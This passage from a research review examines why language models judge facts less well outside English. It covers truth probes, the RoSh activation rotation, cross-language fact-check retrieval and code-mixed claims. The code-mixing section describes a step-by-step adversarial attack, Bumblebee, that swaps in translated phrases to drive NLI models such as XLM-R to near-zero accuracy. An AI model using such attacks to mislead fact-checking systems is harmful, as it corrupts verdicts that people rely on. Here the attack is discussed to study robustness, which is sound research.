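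## Whether models lack the fact or fail to express it

A model that never learned a fact needs more training text or a search for evidence. If a model gives the fact correctly in English but not in Yoruba, developers might be able to recover it without retraining. Ahmad and colleagues tried to measure how much of the gap between languages comes from missing knowledge and how much from failure to express it.

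### The gap on identical claims

They tested eight open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on 1,500 parallel claims, half of them true, in English, Portuguese, Polish, German, Arabic, Chinese, Russian and Turkish. The claims come from BMLAMA, a multilingual test of factual knowledge. For example, "Colorado shares border with Wyoming" is true, while "Croatia shares border with Bulgaria" is a false claim made by replacing the right name with a wrong one. The instructions were in the claim's language, but the answer words were TRUE and FALSE in every language. The table shows each model's AUROC.

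| Model | English | Average of other languages | Gap | Weakest language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 0.857 | 0.740 | 0.116 | Arabic, 0.523 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.834 | 0.704 | 0.130 | Arabic, 0.585 |
| Gemma 9B | 0.878 | 0.838 | 0.040 | Chinese, 0.762 |
| Mistral 24B | 0.888 | 0.866 | 0.022 | Chinese, 0.824 |
| Gemma 27B | 0.860 | 0.833 | 0.027 | Chinese, 0.790 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.885 | 0.879 | 0.006 | Chinese, 0.862 |
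| DeepSeek 67B | 0.875 | 0.861 | 0.014 | Arabic, 0.642 |
| Llama 70B | 0.879 | 0.865 | 0.014 | Chinese, 0.820 |

The average gap across all models is 0.046, but DeepSeek's average seems to leave out Arabic. With Arabic included, DeepSeek's gap is 0.045 and the overall average is 0.050.

The two smallest models have by far the largest gaps, which fits the view that the gap is specific to weak models. The amount of training text in a language explains less. Five of the eight models do worst in Chinese, including Qwen, which comes from a Chinese company. Mistral 7B scored 0.646 in Portuguese and 0.802 in Polish, although the web has more text in Portuguese than in Polish.

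On average, the models misjudged 15.7% of the translated claims they had judged correctly in English. (This is the attack success rate of translation, if translation counts as an edit.) The figure excludes claims that a model got right only in translation.

A software fault at first made DeepSeek's gap look much worse. Its tokenizer silently discarded all non-Latin script, so the model never received the Arabic, Chinese or Russian claims. Its Chinese score was 0.501, as if it lacked the facts entirely, but rose to 0.855 with a working tokenizer.

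### What a probe finds inside the model

A language model computes a list of numbers, called activations, for each token in a claim and updates the list at every layer. Llama 3B uses 3,072 numbers per token and has 28 layers. After the last layer, the output head converts the list into a score for every possible next token, including TRUE and FALSE.

A linear probe is a small separate classifier that takes the activations from one layer, multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

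$$\text{score} = w_1h_1 + w_2h_2 + \dots + w_dh_d + b$$

Here $h_1$ to $h_d$ are the activations. Training on labelled claims sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ but doesn't change the model. If the probe can then separate true from false claims that were not in its training data, the activations must differ systematically between the two groups.

Ahmad and colleagues trained probes for each language on half the claims and tested them on the other half. On Llama 3B's Arabic activations, the best probe reached an AUROC of 0.871, while the model's own verdicts scored 0.523, close to chance.

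Across all the models, probes averaged 0.935 in English and 0.910 in the other languages. Ahmad and colleagues treat this difference, 0.026 before rounding, as a sign that the models represent the facts less well outside English. The models' own verdicts scored lower than the probes, by 0.066 in English and 0.086 in the other languages. Ahmad and colleagues use the additional loss of 0.021 outside English as an estimate of how much more often models fail to express what they represent.

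By these figures, a little under half of the average gap is a failure of expression. But the same calculation for each model gives a different picture:

| Model | Weaker representation | Extra read-out loss |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 0.030 | 0.087 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.070 | 0.060 |
| Gemma 9B | 0.013 | 0.027 |
| Mistral 24B | 0.008 | 0.014 |
| Gemma 27B | 0.017 | 0.010 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.004 | 0.002 |
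| DeepSeek 67B, including Arabic | 0.051 | −0.006 |
| Llama 70B | 0.013 | 0.001 |

The two smallest models account for three-quarters of the read-out loss. Llama 70B and Qwen 32B have almost none, and DeepSeek's problem with Arabic seems to be mostly representation. So failing to express a fact they have is mainly a weakness of small models, at least in these languages.

### Turning Arabic activations towards English

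Ahmad and colleagues' correction, RoSh, assumes that Arabic activations are arranged much like English ones but sit in a different place and face a different way. The output head then looks for the difference between true and false in the wrong direction. The correction has three steps:

1. Subtract the average activation for Arabic claims, which centres the Arabic activations on zero.
2. Rotate the result to line it up with the English activations.
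3. Add the average activation for English claims.

As a formula, with $h$ for the activation, $\mu$ for an average and $R$ for the rotation:

$$h_{\text{new}} = (h - \mu_{\text{Arabic}})\,R + \mu_{\text{English}}$$

To find $R$, the researchers take 750 claims in both languages and centre the activations for each language. They put the Arabic activations in the rows of a matrix $A$ and the English ones, in the same order, in the rows of $B$. They then choose the $R$ that brings $AR$ as close as possible to $B$, subject to $R^\top R = I$, so $R$ cannot stretch or squash the activations. The singular value decomposition gives $A^\top B = U\Sigma V^\top$, and $R = UV^\top$. This step needs translated pairs of claims but no truth labels.

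The paper illustrates this with an example in which each activation has three numbers and the output head uses only the first. In English, two true claims have the activations (2, 1, 0) and (2, −1, 0), and two false ones have (−2, 1, 0) and (−2, −1, 0). The head scores the true claims 2 and the false ones −2. The table shows the same four claims in Arabic, where the average activation is (5, 5, 0).

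| Claim | Arabic activation | Average subtracted | Rotated |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | (4, 7, 0) | (−1, 2, 0) | (2, 1, 0) |
| True | (6, 7, 0) | (1, 2, 0) | (2, −1, 0) |
| False | (4, 3, 0) | (−1, −2, 0) | (−2, 1, 0) |
| False | (6, 3, 0) | (1, −2, 0) | (−2, −1, 0) |

Before the correction, the head reads 4 and 6 for both the true and the false claims, so it can't separate them. The second number separates them perfectly, and a probe would find this. The rotation is a quarter turn, which moves the second number into first place. The English average is zero here, so the last step changes nothing, and each claim ends with exactly its English activation.

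In the real models, the researchers apply the correction at up to three layers, and only at the position where the model is about to answer. They do use truth labels to choose the layers, which they select separately for each language.

After the correction, the average score outside English rose from 0.823 to 0.859, and Llama 3B's Arabic score rose from 0.523 to 0.841. The share of correct English verdicts that became wrong in translation fell from 15.7% to 12.3%. Ahmad and colleagues report that the correction closes 75% of the gap on average, but DeepSeek's average leaves out Arabic. Including it lowers the share of the gap closed from 80% to 22% for DeepSeek and to about 68% overall.

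They also ran a series of controls, which show how much depends on each part of the method. These are averages over all models and the seven languages other than English:

| Change to the activations | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.820 |
| Full correction | 0.853 |
| Rotation only | 0.844 |
| Shift of the average only | 0.834 |
| Full correction at the wrong layer | 0.793 |
| Unconstrained map | 0.786 |
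| Random rotation | 0.658 |
| Rotation fitted to mismatched claims | 0.621 |

The mismatched rotation used the same claims in both languages but paired each with the wrong translation. Its low score shows that the gain depends on pairing claims with their correct translations, and that not every disturbance of the model would help.

The unconstrained map, which can stretch and squash activations as well as rotate them, did worse than no correction. Each activation has at least 3,072 numbers, so 750 pairs are far too few to determine such a map. It can fit those pairs very closely and still distort new claims. The researchers tried only one penalty strength for extreme maps, so a better-tuned version might do less damage.

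### Whether the models knew the facts

A probe can find information that the model never uses. The information may also be present only in a weak sense. If the activations preserve the exact wording of a claim about Croatia, they contain everything a well-informed reader needs to judge it, even if the model has learned nothing about Croatia. The probe result shows more than this, because a simple weighted sum of the activations separates true claims from false ones, but that sum may be measuring something other than truth.

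One possibility is that the probe measures how strongly two names are associated. Of the 1,500 claims, 573 are about twin cities, 308 about shared borders and 217 about official languages. True claims of these kinds link names that often appear together in text. A probe that measured only this association could do well on these claims but fail on the rumour about lemon and dengue, because posts that spread the falsehood also put those two words together. Ahmad and colleagues describe their dataset as a mix of fact-checked news and encyclopedic facts, but the 18 sentence templates they list account for all 1,500 claims.

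A probe might also learn from wording alone. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tests how well a classifier can predict whether a statement is true from its words, without access to the model, and reports performance close to chance on most of the truth datasets it examines. Ahmad and colleagues' controls do not include this check for the BMLAMA claims.

Their probes are also trained and tested on the same templates, which favours them. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on plain statements were nearly perfect from the fourth layer on. But on negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near zero, meaning they almost always ranked false statements above true ones. Probes from the middle layers did much better. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) cites work in which paraphrases and typos, both common in social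 media posts, also made probes less reliable.

RoSh provides better evidence than the probes because it changes the model's own verdicts. It improved scores in 51 of the 56 combinations of model and language. Since its fixed rotation contains no facts about any particular claim, Llama 3B must already have had much of what it needed to judge the Arabic claims. Changing the verdicts matters because the directions that probes find may not affect a model's output. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether they do, and only one type of probe passed while also being robust and transferable.

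Still, the share of the gap that RoSh closes overstates how much of it came from unexpressed knowledge. The read-out failure specific to other languages was only 0.021, but the correction raised scores by 0.036. The excess must come from repairing a loss that also occurs in English, where the models' verdicts score 0.066 below the probes. After correction, Mistral 7B scored 0.896 in Portuguese, compared with 0.834 in English, which the method leaves unchanged by design. If researchers also tuned the English read-out, the remaining gap would probably be larger.

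It is also unclear whether the correction helps a model to express a fact or to find it. RoSh often acts midway through the network, so later layers may use the corrected activations to look up the fact. *Paths Not Taken* (2025) found that models often recall facts through a process centred on English and then translate the answer. Some errors occurred because the question did not engage that process enough, and others because the model translated a correct English answer badly. Correcting both problems raised recall by over 35 percent in the weakest language. Translation should matter little in Ahmad and colleagues' test, because the answer is always an English word.

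### Other ways to align languages

Ghorbanpour, Fierro and colleagues (2026) take a more flexible approach in *Latent-Space Intervention for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency*. For each layer, they train an autoencoder, a small network that compresses activations from different languages into one shared space and then reconstructs them. They aim mainly to make answers agree across languages without lowering accuracy.

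Ahmad and colleagues ran RoSh on the same two tests of factual knowledge, KLAR and mParaRel. The table compares their gains, in percentage points, with those that Ghorbanpour and colleagues reported.

| Test | Latent-space intervention | RoSh |
|---|---|---|
| KLAR, accuracy | +0.44 | +5.63 |
| KLAR, agreement with English | +1.02 | +5.48 |
| mParaRel, agreement with English | +0.27 | +2.24 |

RoSh's gains are five to thirteen times larger than the other study's, but the two studies split the data differently. On KLAR, the three models started from an average accuracy of 81.0% in the RoSh runs and 83.8% in the other study, so RoSh had more room to improve. The final averages, 86.7% and 84.2%, differ much less than the gains do. A fair comparison would run both methods on the same split.

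Translation quality may affect these tests too. Five translation systems produced the mParaRel sentence patterns, which people then reviewed. On claims it got right in English, the model Qwen3-8B was also right in other languages 94.7% of the time when Google had translated the pattern, and 72.5% of the time when either of two other systems had. These groups contain only 90 and 59 claims and may differ in difficulty, but bad translation could explain some of the errors that look like a failure to express a known fact.

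*A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also supports the doubts about unconstrained maps. In its tests on BMLAMA questions, an unconstrained map called INCLINE lowered the accuracy of three models by 0.4, 2.8 and 16 points.

Training worked much better. One method teaches a model to rank the possible answers in the same order in every language. This raised accuracy on BMLAMA by 11 to 20 points, from starting scores of 31% to 40%. The training never showed which answers were correct, so the models must have had many of them already. On multiple-choice exam questions, however, the method changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +2.5 points. Gains on one task also carried over poorly to another unless both used the same answer format. Some of the improvement on BMLAMA may therefore come from learning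 to handle that kind of question.

### Answers that vary from one attempt to the next

A model may also have a fact in every language but produce it less reliably in some. *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance* (Piratla, Jain and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is the main cause of the gap between languages in strong models. In Hindi, for example, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly gives 1992 as the year the organisation Kreeda Bharti was founded, but in Hebrew it often gives another year. Its Hebrew answers scatter around 1992, whereas they should be far from it on average if the model had no access to the fact in that language.

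In their mathematical model, a change of language can narrow the gaps between a language model's scores for possible answers without changing their ranking. Suppose three possible years score 3, 1 and 1 in Hindi, and the first is correct. The standard conversion into probabilities gives it a 79% chance. If all three scores are half as large in Hebrew, the chance falls to 58%. A single Hebrew answer is then wrong about twice as often, but the most common of many answers would usually be right. If a different year scores highest in Hebrew, asking repeatedly would not correct the error.

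Piratla and colleagues tested this on ECLeKTic, a set of questions from Wikipedia pages that exist in only one of twelve languages. They collected ten answers to each question in the original language and in translation. As they averaged more answers, the averages in the two languages grew closer, and for about 90% of questions they became practically indistinguishable. On exam questions that mixed several languages, the figure was about 95%.

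These percentages do not mean that random variation causes 90% of the errors. They cover all questions, including those on which the languages never disagreed. A more practical measure is the share of cases in which a model answers correctly both in the original language and in another one:

| Model | Question alone | Translated into English first | With five added translations |
|---|---|---|---|
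| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.2% | 41.9% | 45.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.3% | 54.7% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 29.0% | 27.9% | 32.5% |
| GPT-5 | 50.9% | 50.1% | 54.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.7% | 36.2% | 35.7% |

Adding translations of the question helped every model, but models other than DeepSeek gained only 4 to 5 points. The translations came with the dataset, so a real system, which has to produce its own, might gain less.

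Names seem to be a large part of the problem. Keeping the names in translated questions in their original form restored 60% to 70% of the accuracy that two earlier Gemini models had lost. A model that only partly recognises a name in another script could well give inconsistent answers. If so, asking it several times would reduce the inconsistency without fixing its cause, and including the original spelling of the name would take less computation.

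Weaker preferences cannot explain the results from small models. Ahmad and colleagues read the scores for TRUE and FALSE directly, so no answer is chosen at random. If changing the language shrank every score by the same factor, the claims would stay in the same order and the AUROC would not change. But Llama 3B's AUROC fell from 0.857 in English to 0.523 in Arabic, where its ranking of claims was little better than chance. The unsteady answers of strong models and the misjudgments of small ones may therefore have different causes.

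### Languages with less text

Portuguese, Polish, German, Arabic, Chinese, Russian and Turkish all have plenty of text. *Truth in Contrast* (Srey, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) includes two harder cases, Hindi and Thai, in a test of 48,680 true and false statements matched across eight languages. Comparing the models' probabilities for "True" and "False" gave an AUROC of 0.74 in English, about 0.70 to 0.72 in five other European languages, 0.64 in Hindi and 0.63 in Thai.

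They also tried a method that doesn't ask the model for a verdict. It compares how probable the model finds the statement's wording after an introduction that calls it factual and after one that calls it non-factual. This might have recovered facts that the models had but struggled to express in a true-or-false answer. It raised the English score to 0.78 but gave only 0.58 in Hindi and 0.60 in Thai. More of the gap in these languages may therefore come from missing or weakly represented knowledge, although both methods rely on the model's output and don't examine its internal state, as a probe would. Some of the loss seems recoverable, because Srey and colleagues improved the scores by aligning them with the English ones without using labels in the other languages.

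The confidence scores from this method matched actual accuracy better in Hindi and Thai than in English. However, a model can be well calibrated without being able to tell true claims from false ones. For example, if half the claims are true, a model that gives each one a 50% chance of being true is perfectly calibrated.

Longer answers can also omit information that a model clearly has. In *Found in Translation*, Gupta, Mehta and colleagues (2025) asked models 150 factual questions in 30 languages and compared the answers with the English ones. Llama 3 8B explained Mendel's three laws of inheritance in 365 words of English. Its Hindi answer was 85 words long in translation, left out most of the content and invented an "allele ratio". Agreement with English was generally lower in certain scripts and language families, and in languages missing from a model's training data.

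None of these studies covers Twi, Wolof or Nepali, where models are most likely to lack the facts. RoSh could be tried in these languages without much new data. The 848 health claims that Azime and colleagues had translated into ten African languages are enough to fit the rotation, though few would be left for testing. RoSh is harder to apply to code-mixed posts because it is unclear which language's average to subtract.

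## Whether the search for evidence fails before the verdict

If the only fact-check of the Nepali claim about lemon and dengue is in English, and the search returns just three Nepali pages about lemon drinks, "not enough evidence" is the right verdict on those pages, even for a verifier that reads both languages perfectly.

### How often fact-checkers meet the same claim in two languages

Searching for fact-checks in other languages is only worthwhile if claims spread between languages. *Lost in Translation* (Quelle, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) estimated how often they do by comparing 251,590 fact-checks in 95 languages. It linked two fact-checks if an embedding model gave their claims a similarity above 0.875, where 1 is the maximum, and treated each linked group as one claim.

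Only 11.7% of claims had more than one fact-check, and about a third of those (roughly 4% of all claims) had fact-checks in more than one language. The 11.7% figure depends heavily on the similarity cut-off and would be 32% at 0.8 and 7% at 0.9.

The 4% also leaves out cases where cross-language search would be most useful. If a rumour spreads in English and Nepali but only an English-language organisation checks it, the rumour counts as an English claim. This must happen often, because 86 of the 181 organisations in the International Fact-Checking Network work in English, while 11 work in Spanish, the next most common language.

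Claims about some subjects are more likely than others to be fact-checked in several languages. Among claims with several fact-checks, the word "Pfizer" was nearly three times as common in those checked in several languages as in those checked in only one, while "law" and "government" were about half as common. A vaccine rumour is therefore more likely to have an English fact-check than a claim about a Nepali law.

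Quelle and colleagues also report that claims change very slightly more when they cross languages. They traced chains of similar claims between the two most different versions in each group. Each extra link lowered the similarity between those two versions by about 0.063, while each extra language lowered it by only 0.002.

### Searching by words and by meaning

BM25, the standard keyword search method, scores pages by the words they share with the claim, as the original FEVER system did. Each repetition of a word adds less to the score, and BM25 lowers the scores of long pages because they contain more words by chance. Without translation, an English page scores zero for a Nepali claim in Devanagari.

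Search with embeddings can work without translation if the embedding model is multilingual. The model turns each page or fact-check into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which the system stores in advance. For each new claim, the system computes an embedding and returns the pages or fact-checks with the most similar ones, often the top ten or twenty.

The usual measure is cosine similarity, which depends on the direction of the two lists and not on their size:

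$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a_1b_1 + a_2b_2 + \dots + a_nb_n}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

Here $\lVert a\rVert$ is the length of $a$, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Real lists have hundreds of numbers or more, but this example uses two. If the Nepali dengue claim is (4, 3) and the English fact-check is (3, 4), their similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. If a Nepali page about lemon drinks is (5, 0), its similarity to the claim is 20/25, or 0.80, so the English fact-check ranks first.

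This only works if the model gives translations similar lists. Quelle and colleagues used LaBSE, which learned partly from pairs of translated sentences with some words hidden in both. The words in one language help to predict the hidden words in the other, which encourages the model to represent the two sentences similarly. If there is too little Nepali training text, the lists may reflect a page's language more than its meaning, and the page about lemon drinks could outrank the fact-check.

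### Finding an existing fact-check

SemEval-2025 Task 7, the contest that Peng and colleagues ran, tested this kind of search on social media posts. In one track, systems searched only fact-checks in the same language as the post. In the other, they searched fact-checks in all languages. The table shows how often at least one correct fact-check was among the first ten results. The last three rows are baselines that the organisers ran without training them for the task.

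| System | Text it searched | Same language | All languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| PINGAN AI (winner) | Not described | 96.0% | 85.9% |
| RACAI | Original | 93.8% | 82.5% |
| TIFIN India | English translation | 93.8% | 81.0% |
| E5-Large | Original | 85.9% | 63.7% |
| GTR-T5-Large | English translation | 73.0% | 70.5% |
| BM25 | English translation | 81.2% | 60.3% |

BM25 scored 21 points lower in the second track than in the first even though every text was in English, so something other than language must have made the second track harder. One likely reason is that there were more fact-checks to search. A Thai post had a few hundred candidates in the first track and 272,447 in the second. The winning system found a match for every Malay post among 686 candidates, and it scored lowest in English, which had by far the most candidates.

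The second track, however, is easier than its name suggests. Of its 5,322 pairs of posts and fact-checks, 1,923 are in a single language, which the organisers included so that systems could not ignore fact-checks in the post's own language. If the winner did as well on these single-language pairs as in the first track, it found a match for roughly 80% of the posts whose fact-check was in another language. Most of the cross-language pairs are Hindi posts with English fact-checks. Only 90 pairs link two languages other than English, so we can learn almost nothing from the contest about tasks such as finding a Hindi fact-check for a Nepali post.

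The scores may also be too low. An inspection of the underlying dataset found many missing links between posts and fact-checks, especially across languages. A system gets no credit for returning a suitable fact-check if nobody has linked it to the post.

RACAI and TIFIN India did about equally well, although one worked on the original text and the other translated everything into English. Translation seems optional for this task with a good multilingual embedding model. The team QUST_NLP found that using both the original and translated text improved search within a language but often made search across languages worse.

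### A correct match that ranks too low

In *Investigating Language and Retrieval Bias in Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection*, Vykopal, Karamolegkou and colleagues (2026) examined how embedding models rank fact-checks, using 1,239 pairs of posts and fact-checks. Multilingual E5 ranked a correct fact-check first for 38.8% of posts and in the top 20 for 88.5%. For about half of the posts, then, a system that reads only the first result would miss a correct fact-check ranked lower in the top 20.

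Some fact-checks may come up too often because they are generic or concern popular subjects, a tendency called retrieval bias. In the clearest example, a fragment of JavaScript that had got into the database by accident as a "claim" ranked first for 12 posts. A bare Google Drive link ranked first for five. The real claim that ranked first most often, about a new Australian law, did so for six posts.

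The evidence that popular fact-checks crowd out others is weaker. Covid-19 and Ukraine were the most common subjects in the results, but they were also common in the data. The counts alone do not show how many of the six posts were about the Australian law.

The JavaScript fragment had an average similarity of 0.81 to the posts, within the range of about 0.8 to 1 for the top results as a whole. A low similarity score therefore does not reliably show that no relevant fact-check exists. Every post in these tests has a match, but Quelle and colleagues estimate that most claims get only one fact-check, so a new claim will often have none. A system that cannot recognise when there is no match may pass an irrelevant fact-check to the verifier.

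A language model can help by rejecting irrelevant candidates. With Qwen3 8B as the filter, the share of posts with a correct fact-check in first place rose from 38.8% to 63.1%. Gemma 3 12B raised it only to 42.8%, and Llama 3.1 8B made almost no difference.

Vykopal and colleagues tested six open models on this filtering step. They used the same pairs, in 20 languages, as in their earlier test of translation. The average macro-F1 was 67.2 when the post and the fact-check were in the same language and 61.0 when they were in different languages. The two sets contain different pairs, so they may also differ in difficulty.

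The "language bias" in the paper's title mostly concerns the language of the instructions. For same-language pairs, translating a bare question from English into the language of the post lowered the score by 4 points on average, while translating a prompt that also described the task raised it by 2. Gemma 3 27B did better with translated instructions for all four kinds of prompt, so English instructions are not always better.

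### Searching for articles in eleven languages

Many claims have no existing fact-check, so the system has to search for evidence. Azime and colleagues tested this search with *AfrIFact*, whose health articles exist in English and ten African languages. Each health claim therefore has eleven relevant documents, one in each language.

They scored the results with nDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain), which rewards relevant documents near the top of the list:

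$$\text{nDCG@}k = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} r_i/\log_2(i+1)}{\text{highest possible value of the same sum}}$$

Here $r_i$ is 1 if the document in position $i$ is relevant and 0 if it isn't. A relevant document adds 1 point in first place, 0.63 in second and 0.5 in third. With $k = 10$, a relevant document below tenth place adds nothing. A perfect ranking scores 1.

The next table shows two scores for each model when it searched documents on all subjects in all eleven languages. The first counts only the article in the claim's own language and removes its translations from the results. The second counts all eleven versions of the article.

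| Embedding model | English claims, own version → all versions | African average, own version → all versions |
|---|---|---|
| Multilingual E5 Large Instruct | 0.614 → 0.229 | 0.421 → 0.113 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.534 → 0.207 | 0.298 → 0.114 |
| AfriE5-Large-Instruct | 0.512 → 0.298 | 0.358 → 0.222 |

Azime and colleagues found that the fall was roughly 50% to 70%, but only about 40% for AfriE5, which its developers adapted to African languages.

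Much of this fall comes from how nDCG is calculated. When all eleven versions of an article count, a perfect top ten earns 4.54 points. A model that always ranked the version in the claim's language first, but found none of the other ten, would earn 1 point and score 0.22. Its score would fall by 78% even though its search within each language was perfect.

By the same arithmetic, some models rarely find the other versions. For African claims, Multilingual E5 scored 0.421 on the claim's own version. That contributes about 0.09 (0.421/4.54) to its total of 0.113 when all versions count, so it found very little in other languages. Own-language results contribute at most 0.08 of AfriE5's 0.222, so most of its score comes from articles in other languages. AfriE5 was somewhat worse than Multilingual E5 at finding the article in the claim's own language, but it would be the better choice when the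 article exists only in another language.

The test is stricter than necessary for a Hausa speaker who has a good Hausa article, since they usually don't need the other ten. But often there is no Hausa article. The Hausa articles in the dataset exist because people translated them for research, and outside the dataset the system might have to find the English original.

### Picking out the right sentences

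Azime and colleagues also tested whether a system can find the relevant sentences once it has the right article. The claim and article are in the same language here, so BM25 needs no translation. The table shows nDCG@3. The embedding rows give the highest score among the six models in each column.

| Subject and method | English | Best African language | African average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health, embeddings | 0.788 | 0.541 (Swahili) | 0.407 |
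| Health, BM25 | 0.781 | 0.514 (Swahili) | 0.381 |
| Culture and news, embeddings | 0.759 | 0.768 (Shona) | 0.521 |
| Culture and news, BM25 | 0.751 | 0.796 (Shona) | 0.542 |

On culture and news, keyword search averaged higher across the African languages than any embedding model, and in Shona it scored higher than any method did in English. Larger models were not much better than smaller ones. On health claims in African languages, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 0.370 and the 0.6-billion-parameter one averaged 0.343.

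Health claims may have the larger gap because the claims and their articles were translated from English separately, and the translators may have chosen different words for the same thing. The culture and news claims come from articles in the same language, so translation did not remove any words they shared.

On health, the embedding models lost nearly as much as BM25, which different word choices should hurt most. The embedding models may represent these languages poorly, or some of the sentences marked as correct may be wrong. The team marked the correct sentences in English and carried the marks over to the translations, although language coordinators checked the results.

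### Evidence in a language the verifier reads badly

When a search finds evidence in a different language from the claim, the verifier must compare the two across languages. Trieu, Nguyen-Tran and colleagues (2026), in *ORBIT*, tested this with small models that read both text and images. They took 2,442 English claims with written evidence and images, used Google to translate the text into eight languages, and tested all 81 combinations of claim and evidence language. The models received the right evidence, so search errors could not cause wrong verdicts.

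The three labels are almost equally common, so random guessing would be right about 33% of the time. The table shows accuracy for English and Tigrinya, a language spoken in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia.

| Claim | Evidence | Gemma 4 E2B | Qwen3-VL 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 48.08% | 55.00% |
| Tigrinya | English | 43.24% | 40.09% |
| English | Tigrinya | 35.34% | 36.98% |
| Tigrinya | Tigrinya | 36.86% | 35.01% |

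With English claims, switching the evidence to Tigrinya lowered both models' scores almost to chance. Switching only the claim lowered scores less, probably because the evidence is longer and contains the facts that decide the verdict. For Tigrinya claims, both models scored 5 to 6 points higher with English evidence than with Tigrinya evidence. A system built on a small model could therefore get better verdicts by searching in English, even when evidence exists in the claim's language.

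This advantage may be smaller in practice. All the evidence was originally written in English and machine-translated into Tigrinya, so only the Tigrinya version could contain translation errors. Evidence originally written in Tigrinya might be easier to read, and it might be the only evidence available for local claims.

Trieu and colleagues also use the name ORBIT for the repair they propose. It adds a fixed list of numbers to the model's activations as it reads the claim or the evidence. The list is the average difference between the activations for English text and for the same text in the other language, much like the shift in Ahmad and colleagues' correction but without the rotation. With evidence in Javanese, Welsh, Māori or Tigrinya, the repair raised the average accuracy of three models by 1.7 to 3.9 points. For Tigrinya evidence, translating everything into English with a small translation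 model helped more, but all three models still averaged below 38% accuracy.

### What a better verifier could not repair

A better verifier would fix the problem with Tigrinya evidence, because the model already has the right text. It could also make up for poorly chosen sentences by reading the whole article. GPT-5.2 did slightly better on the African health claims with the article alone than with both the article and the marked sentences. A low ranking can also be partly corrected, as Qwen3 8B's filtering shows.

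A verifier cannot use a document that the search never returned. In Vykopal and colleagues' test, 11.5% of posts had no correct fact-check in the top 20 results, so even a perfect filter could have kept a correct one for at most 88.5% of posts. The loss is probably much larger for a Hausa claim whose evidence exists only in English, since Multilingual E5 found so few articles in other languages. A strong model may still answer correctly from its training data, which would help with a claim about dengue but not with one about a recent local event. These cases need a better search, such as one that runs the claim in both Hausa and English.

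If no evidence exists in any language, a better search will not help. Somebody has to investigate the claim, and a verifier that returns "not enough evidence" until then is working correctly.

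## Whether mixing languages in one sentence does extra harm

The post "Hot water मा lemon हालेर खायो भने dengue निको हुन्छ" uses Nepali grammar and English nouns. It may be harder to check than the same claim in plain Nepali, because the verifier has to handle two languages at once, or easier, because the words that matter most to the verdict are in English. A proper test would use the same claims in English, Nepali and the mixture, but most studies leave out at least one.

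### Sentences mixed to mislead a model

*Code-Mixing on Sesame Street* (Tan and Joty, 2021) reports the most alarming figures, which come from using code-mixing to attack models that perform natural language inference. These models decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, much as a verifier does when it compares a claim with a passage of evidence.

The stronger of their two attacks, Bumblebee, starts from a pair of English sentences and works in three steps:

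1. It takes translations of both sentences into as many as fourteen other languages.
2. It aligns the words of each translation with the English, to find which foreign phrase matches which English one.
3. It goes through the sentences phrase by phrase, trying the foreign versions and keeping whichever one pushes the model furthest from the right answer.

In one example, "We didn't know where the people were traveling to" became "We didn't know where les gens allaient", and the model no longer classified it as following from the premise. The table shows accuracy on the original sentences, after random swaps, and after adversarial swaps.

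| Model | Original | Random swaps | Chosen swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R large | 79.9% | 75.0% | 8.2% |
| XLM-R base | 74.1% | 65.2% | 3.5% |
| mBERT | 65.7% | 59.2% | 4.5% |

The reported success rate against XLM-R large, 89.75%, is the relative fall from the first column to the last. Random swaps did far less damage, so most of the fall comes from the search for the worst possible combination and not from mixing as such. (The first column averages over all fifteen languages. The models probably did better than that on the English originals, so random swaps may cost more than the table suggests.)

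People don't mix fifteen languages, but the attack also worked with fewer. It reduced XLM-R base's accuracy to 38.5% using only Swahili, and to 29.1% using Hindi and Urdu.

Tan and Joty suspect that the models rely on words the two sentences share. When they put the two sentences in different languages, without mixing either one, XLM-R base lost 8 points. If they are right, a claim that mixes Nepali and English should be easier than a plain Nepali claim to compare with English evidence, and harder to compare with Nepali evidence.

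Training on randomly mixed sentences reduced the 8-point loss to less than 2. It also raised accuracy under the Hindi and Urdu attack to 48.2% and slightly raised accuracy on ordinary sentences.

Birshert and Artemova (2021), in *Call Larisa Ivanovna*, ran similar attacks on models that interpret requests to a flight-booking assistant. Replacing single words with translations cut the share of requests that the models understood completely from 83% to 14%. Inserting phrases from proper translations cut it less, to 35%. The word-by-word attack ignores context, so some of its effect may come from mistranslation.

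### Three collections of code-mixed claims

Three datasets from 2025 contain actual claims in Hinglish, a common mix of Hindi and English. The table gives the best macro-F1 on each. In the second and third, the models received the correct evidence along with the claim.

| Dataset | Code-mixed items | Text that language models wrote | English | Hindi | Code-mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiFACT | 1,500 | No claims or evidence | – | – | 82.1 |
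| IndicClaimBuster | 1,948 | About half the claims, some evidence | 93.9 | 95.7 | 84.6 |
| Towards Inclusive Fact-Checking | 321 | Much of the evidence | 86.9 | 80.2 | 78.2 |

Models score lowest on code-mixed claims in both datasets that allow a comparison. But neither dataset contains the same claims in different languages, and both take their English and Hindi claims from news headlines and their code-mixed claims from tweets.

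Thakur, Sharma and Chopra (2025), in *HiFACTMix*, collected claims by the chief ministers of India's 28 states from speeches, interviews and social media. The claims mix Hindi and English, and on average 55% of the words are English. Their verifier was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 75.2% for the best existing model they tried. There was no all-English or all-Hindi version of the claims for comparison, so these figures can't show whether mixing the languages lowers accuracy.

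The dataset's fourth label is "unverified" in one part of the paper and "partially false" in another. Some of the claims may also be translations, because chief ministers of states such as Tamil Nadu rarely speak Hindi in public.

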